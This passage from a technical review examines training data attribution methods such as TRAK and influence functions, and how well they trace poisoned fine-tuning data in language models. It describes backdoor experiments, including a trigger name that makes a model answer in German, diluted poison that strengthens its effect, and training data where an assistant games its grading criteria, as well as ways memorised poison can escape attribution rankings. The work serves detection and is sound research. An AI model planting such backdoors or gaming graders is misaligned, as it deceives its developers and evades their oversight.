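The explanation they consider most fundamental is that changes in parameters needn't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data raised its rate of harmful answers by 91 percentage points, and fine-tuning it on harmless data raised the rate by 0.24 points, yet both moved the parameters by a distance of about 0.13. However, distance ignores direction. The two fine-tuned models were about 0.18 apart, which is the distance to expect if they had moved at right angles to each other:

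$$\sqrt{0.13^2+0.13^2}\approx0.18$$

The influence formula accounts for direction because it multiplies the change in the parameters by the query's gradient, so this comparison is weak evidence against the formula.

Later work suggests that much of the failure came from the approximations. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses the same kind of straight-line estimate but computes its slope exactly, by differentiating through the training run. When they removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data from a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while older approximations did no better than guessing. A straight-line estimate can therefore be accurate for a language model when the change is as mild as removing a random 1% of the data, but it might not predict the effect of removing every poisoned document.

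### The path of training matters

The influence formula uses only the final parameters, not the path that training took to reach them. If a problem has a single minimum, the path makes no difference, because every order of the data and every working optimiser leads to that minimum. A language model's final parameters do depend on the path, which helps to explain why the scores in *f-INE* changed with the order of the data.

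The optimiser can determine whether a training example has any effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b-it on data designed to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. With AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the three runs reached success rates between 88% and 98%. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the model never answered in German at any of three learning rates. Insufficient training could be part of the reason.

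The point at which training stops can matter just as much. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, the model learned to answer Michael in German within the first few passes through the data in all nine runs. In six of them the behaviour later disappeared, although the data hadn't changed. In those six runs, influence scores from an early checkpoint and from the end of training would describe two models with opposite behaviour.

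The rescaling in LESS and TrackStar corrects for the optimiser at one point in training but doesn't reconstruct the sequence of steps.

Models also go through several stages of training, and a gradient at the end of fine-tuning reflects all of them. A training summary about China may resemble a query about China because of what the model learned in pretraining, even if that summary taught it nothing new. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, try to remove this resemblance by subtracting the score that the base model gives before fine-tuning. They also average over checkpoints, because scores vary with how closely the model has fitted the data. With $s_i(m)$ as the score of example $m$ after pass $i$ through the data, and $s_0(m)$ as its score in the base model, the corrected score is

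$$s(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(m)-s_0(m)$$

where $N$ is the number of passes. Suppose one document scores 9 in the base model and an average of 10 during fine-tuning, while another goes from 1 to 6. The first document ranks higher without the correction, but the corrected scores are 1 and 5. The full method also contrasts correct answers with wrong ones, as Ladhak and colleagues did.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on news summaries in which they had replaced place names, such as England with China. They measured the probability that a planted example outranks an ordinary one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on the England-to-China swap, the full method scored 0.93, compared with 0.85 without the averaging and 0.68 without the subtraction. BM25 scored 0.78, and the contrastive method of Ladhak and colleagues, which had done well on an older summarisation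 model, scored 0.59. Across three models with 7 billion parameters and four swaps, the full method scored between 0.82 and 0.94.

The result is good evidence that knowledge from pretraining can distort a trace of fine-tuning data. It is weaker evidence that the corrected score measures causal effect, because the test measures whether the method finds planted examples, not how the model changes when they are removed. The derivation also drops the Hessian and replaces an unknown matrix with a single adjustable number. The method needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and it can't trace poison that entered during pretraining, because the subtraction removes what the base model had already learned. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor would be especially hard to trace, since it entered during pretraining but became much stronger during clean fine-tuning.

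### Removal is not a small change

As Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of an image classifier's training data, the error of the straight-line estimate rose sharply, and starting training from the finished parameters became a worse substitute for retraining from scratch.

Part of the error has a simple cause. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian, but the formula keeps the Hessian fixed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this. If $g_m$ is the example's gradient and $H_m$ its own contribution to the Hessian, the estimated change in the parameters becomes

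$$(H-H_m)^{-1}g_m\quad\text{instead of}\quad H^{-1}g_m$$

For logistic regression and similar models, this correction multiplies the original estimate by $1/(1-h_m)$. The leverage $h_m$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from that example. In the word-count model every leverage is 0.1, so the correction raises the estimated effect of removing one "Rome" from 0.4 to 0.44. The true effect is 0.59.

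The examples' leverages sum to at most the number of parameters. With 2,048 parameters and 9,600 examples, as in two of Rubinstein and Hopkins's datasets, the average leverage can reach 0.21, which corresponds to a correction factor of about 1.27. When there are as many parameters as examples, leverages can approach 1 and uncorrected scores can be far too small.

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data for classifiers of images, sounds and emails. The corrected predictions stayed close to the results of retraining, while the uncorrected ones usually underestimated the effect. They also showed that some poison can distort the uncorrected scores but not the corrected ones.

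The tests didn't include language models, where each document contributes curvature through many tokens, so the correction is no longer a single factor. The correction might also make less difference for these models. In the tests, the two kinds of score agreed under a strong penalty on large parameters, because removing an example doesn't change the penalty's curvature. Heavy damping works in a similar way.

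A group's corrected score is still the sum of its examples' corrected scores. In the word-count model, the corrected estimate for removing both "Rome" examples is 0.89, while the true effect is infinite. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested an estimate that recomputes the Hessian for each removed group. It is much more accurate than the uncorrected scores, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group, and the most influential group can no longer be found by taking the examples with the highest scores.

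### One gradient for a whole document

A document's gradient is the average of the gradients from its tokens, or their sum if the method doesn't divide by length. Before any scaling to unit length, its score is therefore the average or sum of the tokens' scores. This loses information when a few tokens have a strong effect and the rest push the other way. Suppose a poisoned document has 200 tokens. Four of them support the suspect output with a score of 50 each, and the other 196 oppose it slightly, with −1 each:

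$$4\times50-196\times1=4$$

The total is close to zero, so the document would rank among thousands of irrelevant ones. If the method divides by length, the score is 0.02. Scaling the gradient to a norm of 1 doesn't solve this, because the ordinary tokens still determine most of its direction.

EK-FAC and the Bayesian method can score tokens or short passages separately, which avoids the cancellation but produces many more scores to store and search. An investigator could then rank documents by their highest passage score instead of their average score, although with hundreds of passages in each document, some will score highly by chance.

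Pooling over parameters can hide a signal in the same way. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) found that gradients from some parts of an image generator predicted the results of retraining much better than gradients from other parts. They learn a weight for each part and report more accurate attribution for both images and text. The weights come from the top examples in an existing method's ranking, so if that ranking is badly wrong, the weights could reinforce its errors.

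Splitting documents into tokens doesn't help if the behaviour isn't visible in any token. Gemma, for example, learned to answer in German from training data that consisted only of lists of numbers.

### Poison that needs clean data to work

Clarke and colleagues used those lists to show how strongly the effects of training examples can depend on one another. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers contained no German words, but earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text when another model built from the same base model is trained on that text. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German.

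Next they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The student then answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the additional training steps don't explain this result. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean data, the student answered in German for at most 4% of the prompts.

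A test on misaligned behaviour is closer to a realistic risk. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt asked an assistant to game the criteria used to grade its work, and the assistant did so. Developers sometimes add such a prompt, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and doesn't show it elsewhere. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

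Clarke and colleagues then asked each model unrelated open-ended questions, and another model judged whether the answers were misaligned. When all the training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Replacing about 776 of the 970 poisoned examples with clean ones, which left 20% poisoned, raised the rate under the inoculation prompt to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%. These rates come from the point in each run where misalignment was highest, so they overstate what a developer would find at an arbitrary stopping point.

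The clean data had to resemble the poison without containing the trigger. When the clean examples were school mathematics problems, 6.0% of answers were misaligned, no more than with poison alone. With general instructions, the rate was 9.7%. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, and so did deleting the names from every example. About 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to produce the effect.

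The effect also appeared when the training data openly contained the unusual content. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which it gave a user named Michael obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. It then answered Michael's general questions in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which it gave other users current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, though the model that judged the answers was lenient.

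It is unknown how common the effect is outside these experiments. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of the work, Clarke and colleagues stress that they used small models and datasets they built themselves. The language models had about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the runs used LoRA. Some poison also works without clean data. Training on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned, and adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

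Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two features, the task and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data don't show which one goes with the trait. The regression penalises large coefficients, and because the task is a much stronger feature than the trigger, a single name, linking the trait to the task takes a smaller coefficient. The student therefore associates the trait, German, with continuing number lists, which doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so only the name can explain the trait.

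Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. The share of the trait that the student links to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and with identical tasks, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

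$$L=\frac{1}{1+0.3+30}\approx0.03$$

Adding 100,000 clean examples reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 0.76. Doubling the poison instead leaves it at 0.03. The regression doesn't explain why the optimiser matters, or why Gemma learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

Measurements inside the network support this account. Compared with the original model, the internal states of a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists had shifted slightly towards German on all kinds of prompts, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, although the student never answered in German. A student trained on only 5,000 of those lists plus the clean data had shifted by 600 units for Michael. Counting German answers could hide a small effect until it crosses some threshold, but the interaction also appears in the internal states, so it is not just a result of the counting.

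No fixed score for each example can describe this behaviour. In another experiment, every training set contained 30,000 lists. Students trained only on poisoned lists never answered in German, and neither did those trained only on clean lists. If each list had a fixed effect and the effects added up, a mixture with 30% poison would have to give

$$0.3\times0\%+0.7\times0\%=0\%$$

The measured rate was 58.7%. Changing the scores can't correct the prediction, because any additive method that is right about the two pure datasets must predict zero for the mixture.

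Even perfect removal experiments would give effects that don't sum to the total. In the mixture that produced 72% German answers, removing either all the poisoned lists or all the clean ones would eliminate the behaviour, so both groups are counterfactual causes, although only one is poison. Each group has an effect of 72 percentage points, and together they sum to 144, twice the amount to be explained.

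A ranking computed on the mixed dataset could still be useful. The regression predicts that one more poisoned list would affect that student about 400 times as much as one more clean list, so the poison should rank first. The order would reverse if poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. These predictions don't test any attribution method, but they suggest that rankings are safer than sums of scores when the poison is rare.

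A document's effect on a model may depend on the rest of the training data, so an investigator who fine-tunes a model on suspect documents alone could wrongly clear them. Removing the documents from the full dataset and retraining tests the combination that produced the behaviour. For the same reason, a developer who screens a new dataset by itself can't be sure that it will stay harmless after mixing it with others.

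## How TRAK works and how it is adapted to text

Statisticians have an accurate formula for the effect of removing one training example from a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no predictions. TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, adapts this formula to neural networks. Park and colleagues approximate a network by a logistic regression, apply the formula, and average the results over several networks.

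### Turning a network into a logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds of the answer. If a network gives the correct answer a probability $p$, TRAK uses the same quantity as its output function:

$$f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 gives $f = 0$, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.99 gives 4.6. The training loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. This works for any number of possible answers, because $f$ compares the correct answer with all the others combined.

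The first of TRAK's five steps replaces the output on an example $z$ with a straight line around the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+\nabla f(z;\theta^*)^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The approximate output is linear in the parameters, so the gradient $\nabla f$ serves as the input to a logistic regression. Log-odds suit this linear approximation better than the loss does, because the loss is a strongly curved function of the log-odds and a straight line fits it poorly.

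Each gradient still has as many numbers as the model has parameters. The second step multiplies it by a random matrix $P$, which compresses it to $k$ numbers:

$$\phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla f(z;\theta^*)$$

A 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss implies that such a projection is likely to approximately preserve the dot products between gradients. These dot products matter because they determine how a training step on one example changes the model's output on another, provided the gradients stay roughly constant during training.

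### The score for one model

The third step estimates the effect of removing an example. It starts from the trained parameters, takes the example out, and makes a single step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic fit to the remaining loss. Simplified, the resulting score for training example $i$ is

$$\tau_i=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient of the query, and $\phi_i$ is that of training example $i$. The rows of the matrix $\Phi$ are the vectors $\phi_i$, one for each training example, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct answer on example $i$. A positive score means that the example supports the output.

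This is closely related to an influence function. The loss gradient of example $i$ is $-(1-p_i)\nabla f_i$, and the Gauss-Newton matrix for this loss is

$$G=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\nabla f_j\nabla f_j^{\top}$$

Putting both into the influence formula gives $\nabla f(z)^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla f_i\,(1-p_i)$. TRAK computes the same expression with compressed gradients, but leaves out the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$. It also doesn't divide by one minus the example's leverage, the correction Rubinstein and Hopkins recommend for influence functions. TRAK adds no damping and relies on the projection to make the matrix invertible, which requires $k$ to be no larger than the number of training examples.

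Park and colleagues chose these simplifications by experiment. On a classifier of cats and dogs, the simplified score had an LDS of 0.499. Restoring the leverage correction did not change the LDS, and restoring the weights alone lowered it to 0.403. Removing the factor $1-p_i$ lowered it to 0.391, and removing the inverse matrix lowered it to 0.056.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three training examples with compressed gradients $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the query has the gradient $(1,0)$. Then

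$$\Phi^{\top}\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}=\left(\tfrac12,\,0\right)$$

| Example | Compressed gradient | $1-p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 | ½ × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |

C's score is zero because its gradient is at right angles to the query's. A and B have the same gradient, so the inverse matrix halves both their scores. If B were the only example with that gradient, its score would be 0.60. A scores much lower than B because the model already gives A's answer a probability of 0.9, so the gradient of A's loss is small.

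The scores are better suited to ranking than to predicting the size of a change. Restoring the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ would keep A and B in the same order but make their scores about six times as large, at 0.30 and 1.82.

### Averaging and removing small scores

The fourth step reduces the effect of chance in training by averaging over $M$ models. Each one trains on its own random subset of the data, for instance half of it. TRAK splits the score into two parts, the factor $1-p_i$ and the expression before it, here called $a_i$. It averages each part over the $M$ models and then multiplies the two averages:

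$$\tau_i=\operatorname{mean}(a_i)\times\operatorname{mean}(1-p_i)$$

In the test on cats and dogs, averaging complete scores instead lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.416.

Park and colleagues train on random subsets partly to deal with duplicates, because some subsets will contain a document but not its copy. TRAK scores all examples with every model because this worked slightly better, although in principle a model can only provide scores for the examples it trained on.

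The fifth step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With an amount of 0.1, scores of 0.05 and 0.30 become 0 and 0.20. The idea is that most outputs depend on few training examples, so small scores are mostly noise. The step helped on image tasks with 10 and 1,000 classes but not on the two tasks with two classes, and Park and colleagues treat it as optional.

### What the formula implies for memorised poison

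Park and colleagues did not test TRAK on poison, but the formula suggests a weakness. Suppose an attacker plants 250 copies of a text, and the model memorises it so well that $1-p$ is 0.02. If the query has the same gradient as the copies, and no other examples contribute much to the matrix in that direction, each copy scores

$$\frac{0.02}{250}=0.00008$$

A harmless example that the model predicts less well might have $1-p=0.6$ and a tenth of its gradient pointing in the same direction. If many other examples account for the rest of its gradient, it scores about $0.1\times0.6/250=0.00024$, three times as much as a poisoned copy. Enough such examples could push all the poisoned copies far down the ranking.

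Dropping the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ makes the copies' scores even smaller. With the weights, the small $1-p$ would also appear in the matrix and cancel, so each copy would score about 0.0041. But the harmless example's score would grow by the same factor, so the poison's score would rise only relative to examples that affect the query in other directions.

Averaging over models trained on random halves of the data should help with a single memorised document. Its $1-p$ may be 0.02 in models that trained on it and 0.9 in the others, for an average of 0.46. Averaging wouldn't help much with 250 copies, because each half would contain about 125 of them and every model would memorise the text. Using models from early in training, before memorisation, might raise the copies' attribution scores.

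An investigator can also group near-identical documents and add up their scores. The 250 copies then have a combined score of 0.02, far more than the harmless example. The investigator has to do this before the fifth step, which could set every copy's score to zero.

### From labels to tokens

A language model chooses each token from its vocabulary, so every prediction is a classification with tens of thousands of possible labels. Park and colleagues compute the log-odds of each correct token and add them up:

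$$f(z)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The experiments used mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters. The training examples were short encyclopedia passages with the subject or object hidden, and the model could use the text on both sides to compute each hidden token's probability. The sum covered only the hidden tokens, so it included just a few tokens, nearly all of which belonged to the fact in question.

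For a chatbot, the sum can cover hundreds of tokens in each training document. Each token has its own probability, so it is unclear which probability to use in the factor $1-p$. Suppose a document has two tokens, which the model predicts with probabilities 0.99 and 0.2. Separate weights for the tokens would be 0.01 and 0.8. If both get the average, 0.405, the gradient of the easy token counts about forty times as much. Using the probability of the whole text is no better. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, so $1-p$ is practically 1 and the factor has almost no effect.

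Separate token weights match the training loss, whose gradient is

$$-\sum_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla f_t$$

The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of $\log p$ divided by $1-p$, so for a token with a probability of 0.99 it is a hundred times as large as the gradient of $\log p$. Summing log-odds in the query can therefore give predictable words, such as "of" after "because", as much weight as the surprising word that the investigator cares about. For a long suspect passage, restricting the sum to the relevant tokens matters even more than with an ordinary log-probability.

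Cutting the data into blocks of equal length avoids the choice between summing over tokens, which favours long documents, and averaging, which dilutes short passages of evidence. For training examples, the sum should include only the tokens that counted towards the training loss. If the developer trained only on a chatbot's answers, the user's questions should serve as context but be left out of the sum. For the query, the sum should include the suspect answer but not the prompt.

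The TRAK library currently has ready-made output functions for image classification, matching images with captions, and text classification, but not for left-to-right generation. According to its documentation, the user has to define an output function for a new task. The documentation's example for the text classifier BERT computes the log-odds as the correct label's raw score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other labels' scores. This avoids calculating $1-p$ directly, which is inaccurate when $p$ is close to 1. The user must also supply the weight that links the output to the loss, which involves choosing between token weights and document weights.

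The *dattri* library (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes a loss function and a target function from the user, and the two may differ. For a small text generator trained on Shakespeare, Deng, Li and colleagues cut the data into 3,921 blocks of 256 tokens each, so length made no difference. The library by Quirke and colleagues can give scores per token or per sequence and lets users exclude chosen tokens. It collects gradients of the loss, in which each token's term already includes its own factor $1-p_t$.

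### Projection size, number of models and cost

A larger projection preserves the dot products better, but Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with $k$ up to a point and then fell. They suggest that a smaller projection also suppresses noise. The best size grew with the number of models. They projected each gradient to 4,000 numbers for BERT and mT5-small, and to 15,000 to 20,000 for their larger image tasks. Deng and colleagues tried only projection sizes of 512 and 2,048.

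At two bytes per number, the 1.56 million training passages in the mT5 test take about 12.5 GB for each model, or 125 GB for the ten models that Park and colleagues used. The projection matrix would be far larger, at more than 1 TB for 300 million parameters and only 1,024 outputs, so their program generates its entries as needed instead of storing them.

The number of models has a large effect on accuracy. For the classifier of cats and dogs, the LDS was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and about 0.5 with a hundred. Each additional model requires a training run and a pass over the data to compute gradients:

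$$\text{total time}=M\times(\text{training time}+\text{gradient time})$$

This took 640 minutes on one A100 GPU with ten fine-tuned BERT models and 50,000 training examples. Park and colleagues report about two hours on eight A100s for the same task. Once the models are trained, scoring time is roughly proportional to their number. For a small image classifier, Deng and colleagues measured 37 seconds with one model, 316 with ten and 1,549 with fifty.

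Saved checkpoints can replace some of the training runs. On images with ten classes, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.355 from a hundred separate models, and 0.329 from a hundred checkpoints taken from only five models. Stopping training early also saves time, but the LDS was 0.265 after 10 passes through the data, compared with 0.308 after 25. The library by Deng and colleagues can also imitate an ensemble by switching off different random parts of one model.

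For a pretrained model, checkpoints are usually the only option, because repeating the pretraining ten times for one investigation is impractical. Checkpoints also keep the analysis on the suspect model, whereas newly trained models would show only what training on the same data tends to produce.

Computing gradients only for LoRA's added matrices reduces the work before projection. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. Quirke and colleagues suggest adjusting the rank to control the amount of computation attribution needs. If the developer fine-tuned with LoRA, these gradients cover everything that fine-tuning could change, but if fine-tuning changed all the parameters, gradients for newly added matrices show only part of the effect. Park and colleagues found that using only the last layer cut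 the LDS on ten-class images from 0.413 to 0.120. LoRA matrices usually sit in many layers and should lose less, but this is worth checking with a small retraining test first.

### Where the approximations go wrong

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) derives the error that each approximation adds. In two extreme cases, it compares TRAK with the true effect of retraining without one example. The query is itself the training example in the strong case and is independent of the training data in the weak case.

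The straight-line approximation can produce an error as large as the effect it is meant to estimate, in both cases. The Newton step adds very little. Projection shrinks the scores, and it shrinks the strong ones more. If $d$ is the number of parameters, strong scores fall in proportion to $k/d$ and weak ones only to $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $B$ as the length of the true parameter vector, and ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the ratio of strong to weak scores changes from $B$ to

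$$B\sqrt{k/d}$$

If $B$ is 100 and the projection keeps one dimension in a hundred, strong scores are still about ten times as large as weak ones. If it keeps one in ten thousand, the difference disappears. TRAK therefore separates the two groups reliably only if $k$ is much larger than $d/B^2$.

Tong and colleagues checked this with a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. The table shows the ratio of the 5th percentile of the strong scores to the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

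| Stage | Ratio of low strong scores to high weak scores |
|---|---|
| True effect of retraining | 1.66 |
| After the straight-line approximation | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 1.49 |
| Projection to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projection to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projection to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projection to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

The straight-line approximation raised the 5th percentile of the strong scores from 0.11 to 0.18. The groups stayed apart, but the sizes of the scores were wrong and the exact order of examples changed. Tests on real images gave similar results. An investigator can therefore use TRAK to list candidates, but shouldn't give much weight to whether a document ranks third or thirtieth.

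Averaging complete scores over $M$ models with independent projections relaxes the condition from $k \gg d/B^2$ to $Mk \gg d/B^2$. TRAK instead averages the two parts separately. This doesn't destroy the separation, but it leaves an error in the size of the scores that adding models doesn't remove.

The main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, a smooth model, and a loss with a well-behaved minimum. Tong and colleagues show that simple linear models and networks with one hidden layer can meet the model conditions. Language models are far outside this range, and the mT5 test had 300 million parameters and 1.56 million examples. Its projection kept one dimension in 75,000. For models with more parameters than examples, Tong and colleagues outline a version with a penalty on large parameters but don't prove the full result.

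The theory also assumes that training examples are independent draws, which near-identical poisoned documents are not.

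## How accurate TRAK is on language models

### Tracing facts in mT5

In 2023, Park and colleagues tested TRAK on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing benchmark. They fine-tuned mT5-small on about 1.56 million encyclopedia passages, each labeled with the facts it states, and chose facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning. For each fact, they used several methods to rank the passages that state it along with 300 other passages. BM25, which only matches words, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

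They then chose 50 of these facts and checked which passages the model had needed. For each fact, they removed the 500 passages that TRAK ranked highest from the training data and fine-tuned new models. They did the same with BM25's top 500, and with every passage labelled as stating one of the facts. The original model's accuracy on the 50 facts was 100%.

| Passages removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy |
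|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top-ranked | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top-ranked | 18,146 | 10% |
| All those labelled as stating a fact | 10,780 | 12% |

The models still answered 88% of the questions correctly when no labelled source remained. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low rank reflects a flaw in the benchmark, because a passage that states a fact may not be what taught the model that fact. Some labels may be wrong, though Park and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. A model could also combine two facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it could learn a pattern from a passage that calls someone from Bulgaria "Bulgarian", which helps it to call someone from Korea "Korean".

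The result is good evidence that the passages TRAK found were more influential than those BM25 found, since the two sets were almost the same size. It is weaker evidence that TRAK found the causes of any one answer. The models still got 66% of the facts right without TRAK's passages, and a passage removed because of one fact may have affected another. The comparison between TRAK and the labelled set is less fair, because the labelled set was 40% smaller.

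The figures are averages over eight models, but 50 facts is a small sample. If the facts were a random sample of all those the model had learned, the 34% would have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. The experiment also lacks a control in which random training data is removed. It used only facts that a fine-tuned model had answered correctly, so a new model trained on all the data would probably still miss a few. Those misses could explain much of the 10% and 12%, but not the gap between them and 34%.

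### Predicting the effect of random removals

TRAK's best published linear datamodeling score (LDS) on text is 0.589, which it reached when averaged over 100 models. Park and colleagues measured this on BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Because BERT was choosing between two labels, the score is weak evidence of TRAK's accuracy on models that generate text.

In 2024, Deng and colleagues tested TRAK and other attribution methods on two small models, a text model with 10.7 million parameters trained on Shakespeare and a music model with 13.3 million trained on piano performances. Their queries were samples the models generated, which is closer to an investigator's task than tracing text from a test set. They compared each method's predictions with the outputs of 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. Only TRAK had an LDS clearly above zero, and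 only when it averaged over several models. Deng and colleagues show these scores as bar charts without exact values.

The benchmark doesn't establish that TRAK is more accurate than influence functions on text. The versions of influence functions it tested exceeded its time or memory limits on both generators, and it didn't include EK-FAC or LoGra.

In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li and colleagues compared TRAK with both methods on a larger model. They trained GPT-2-small from scratch on 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained 100 more models on random halves of the data and used 487 held-out sequences as queries.

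Unlike the original, their version of TRAK uses only the final checkpoint of one model, takes gradients of the loss instead of the log-odds, and adds damping. It keeps 196,608 numbers per gradient, compared with 4,000 in the mT5 test. Their EK-FAC is a hybrid that combines LoGra's compressed gradients with EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature.

| Method | LDS | LDS with learned weights | Tail-patch score | Tail-patch score with learned weights |
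|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | 0.39% | – |
| TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 | 4.66% | 5.60% |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 0.129 | 6.34% | 6.54% |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 | 7.77% | 7.88% |
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 | 5.54% | 6.09% |

Each LDS without learned weights has a margin of error of about 0.01, so EK-FAC's lead over TRAK is probably real, while TRAK's lead over LoGra is less certain. All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.127 accounts for only about 1.6% of the variation in the models' ranks. Chance in training probably explains little of why the scores are low, because a perfect method would still score about 0.85 with the amount of noise that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

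### Why the two measures disagree

EK-FAC has the best LDS in this test, but TRAK has the best tail-patch score. One reason is that the measures use different parts of the ranking. LDS tests a method's predictions for random halves of the data. Each prediction adds up scores for about 116,000 sequences, so small errors in ordinary scores accumulate. The tail-patch score depends only on the 128 highest-ranked sequences, or 0.055% of the data.

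Suppose those 128 sequences account for 5% of the variance between the retrained models. A method that scores them perfectly and gives every other sequence a zero would have a correlation of only

$$\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$$

with the true results, although its top 128 could not be better. TRAK may be relatively good at the top of the ranking and worse further down.

The measures also test different changes to training. The LDS tests the effect of leaving out half the data throughout training, whereas the tail-patch score tests the effect of one extra step at the end. TracIn has the worst tail-patch score, even though its dot products directly predict the gain from a small step of plain gradient descent. This could be because the optimisers that developers use for language models usually rescale the step for each parameter. Errors from compressing the gradients could also explain it.

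The tail-patch result is more relevant to an investigator deciding which documents to read first, while the LDS is more relevant to predicting what a large change to the dataset would do. Neither result shows whether TRAK would find poison, because the data contained none.

Li and colleagues' tail-patch scores aren't comparable with Chang and colleagues' because Li and colleagues took one training step on all 128 sequences together, while Chang and colleagues took a separate step on each example.

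### What learned weights add

The learned weights let some parts of the model count for more than others. To derive them, Li and colleagues treat the score from each group of parameters as a noisy measurement of the true influence $I$:

$$a_j=\alpha_j I+\epsilon_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the strength of the signal in group $j$, and the noise $\epsilon_j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$. If the noise is independent between groups, the total is most reliable when each group's weight is proportional to $\alpha_j/\sigma_j^2$.

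Suppose two groups both have a signal strength of 1, but their noise variances are 1 and 4. With equal weights, the ratio of signal to noise is $2^2/(1+4)=0.8$, which is worse than the 1.0 from the first group alone. Weights of 1 and 0.25 raise the ratio to 1.25, so adding the noisier group helps if it gets less weight.

The true values of $\alpha_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are unknown, so Li and colleagues choose the weights that maximize the highest scores relative to the norm of the whole score vector. They reason that this norm mostly reflects noise, because most training examples have almost no influence on a given query.

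The weights raised TRAK's LDS by 0.019 and EK-FAC's by 0.032. They raised TRAK's tail-patch score by 0.10 percentage points, the smallest gain of the four methods. TracIn gained the most on that measure but still scored well below unweighted TRAK, so the choice of method made more difference than the weights did.

Li and colleagues learned the weights from 523 other sequences in the same dataset. An investigator with a single strange output would have to learn the weights from different text, so the weights might suit that output less well. In tests on an image generator, the learned weights were similar across datasets, which is mildly encouraging.

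### Tests on one fixed training run

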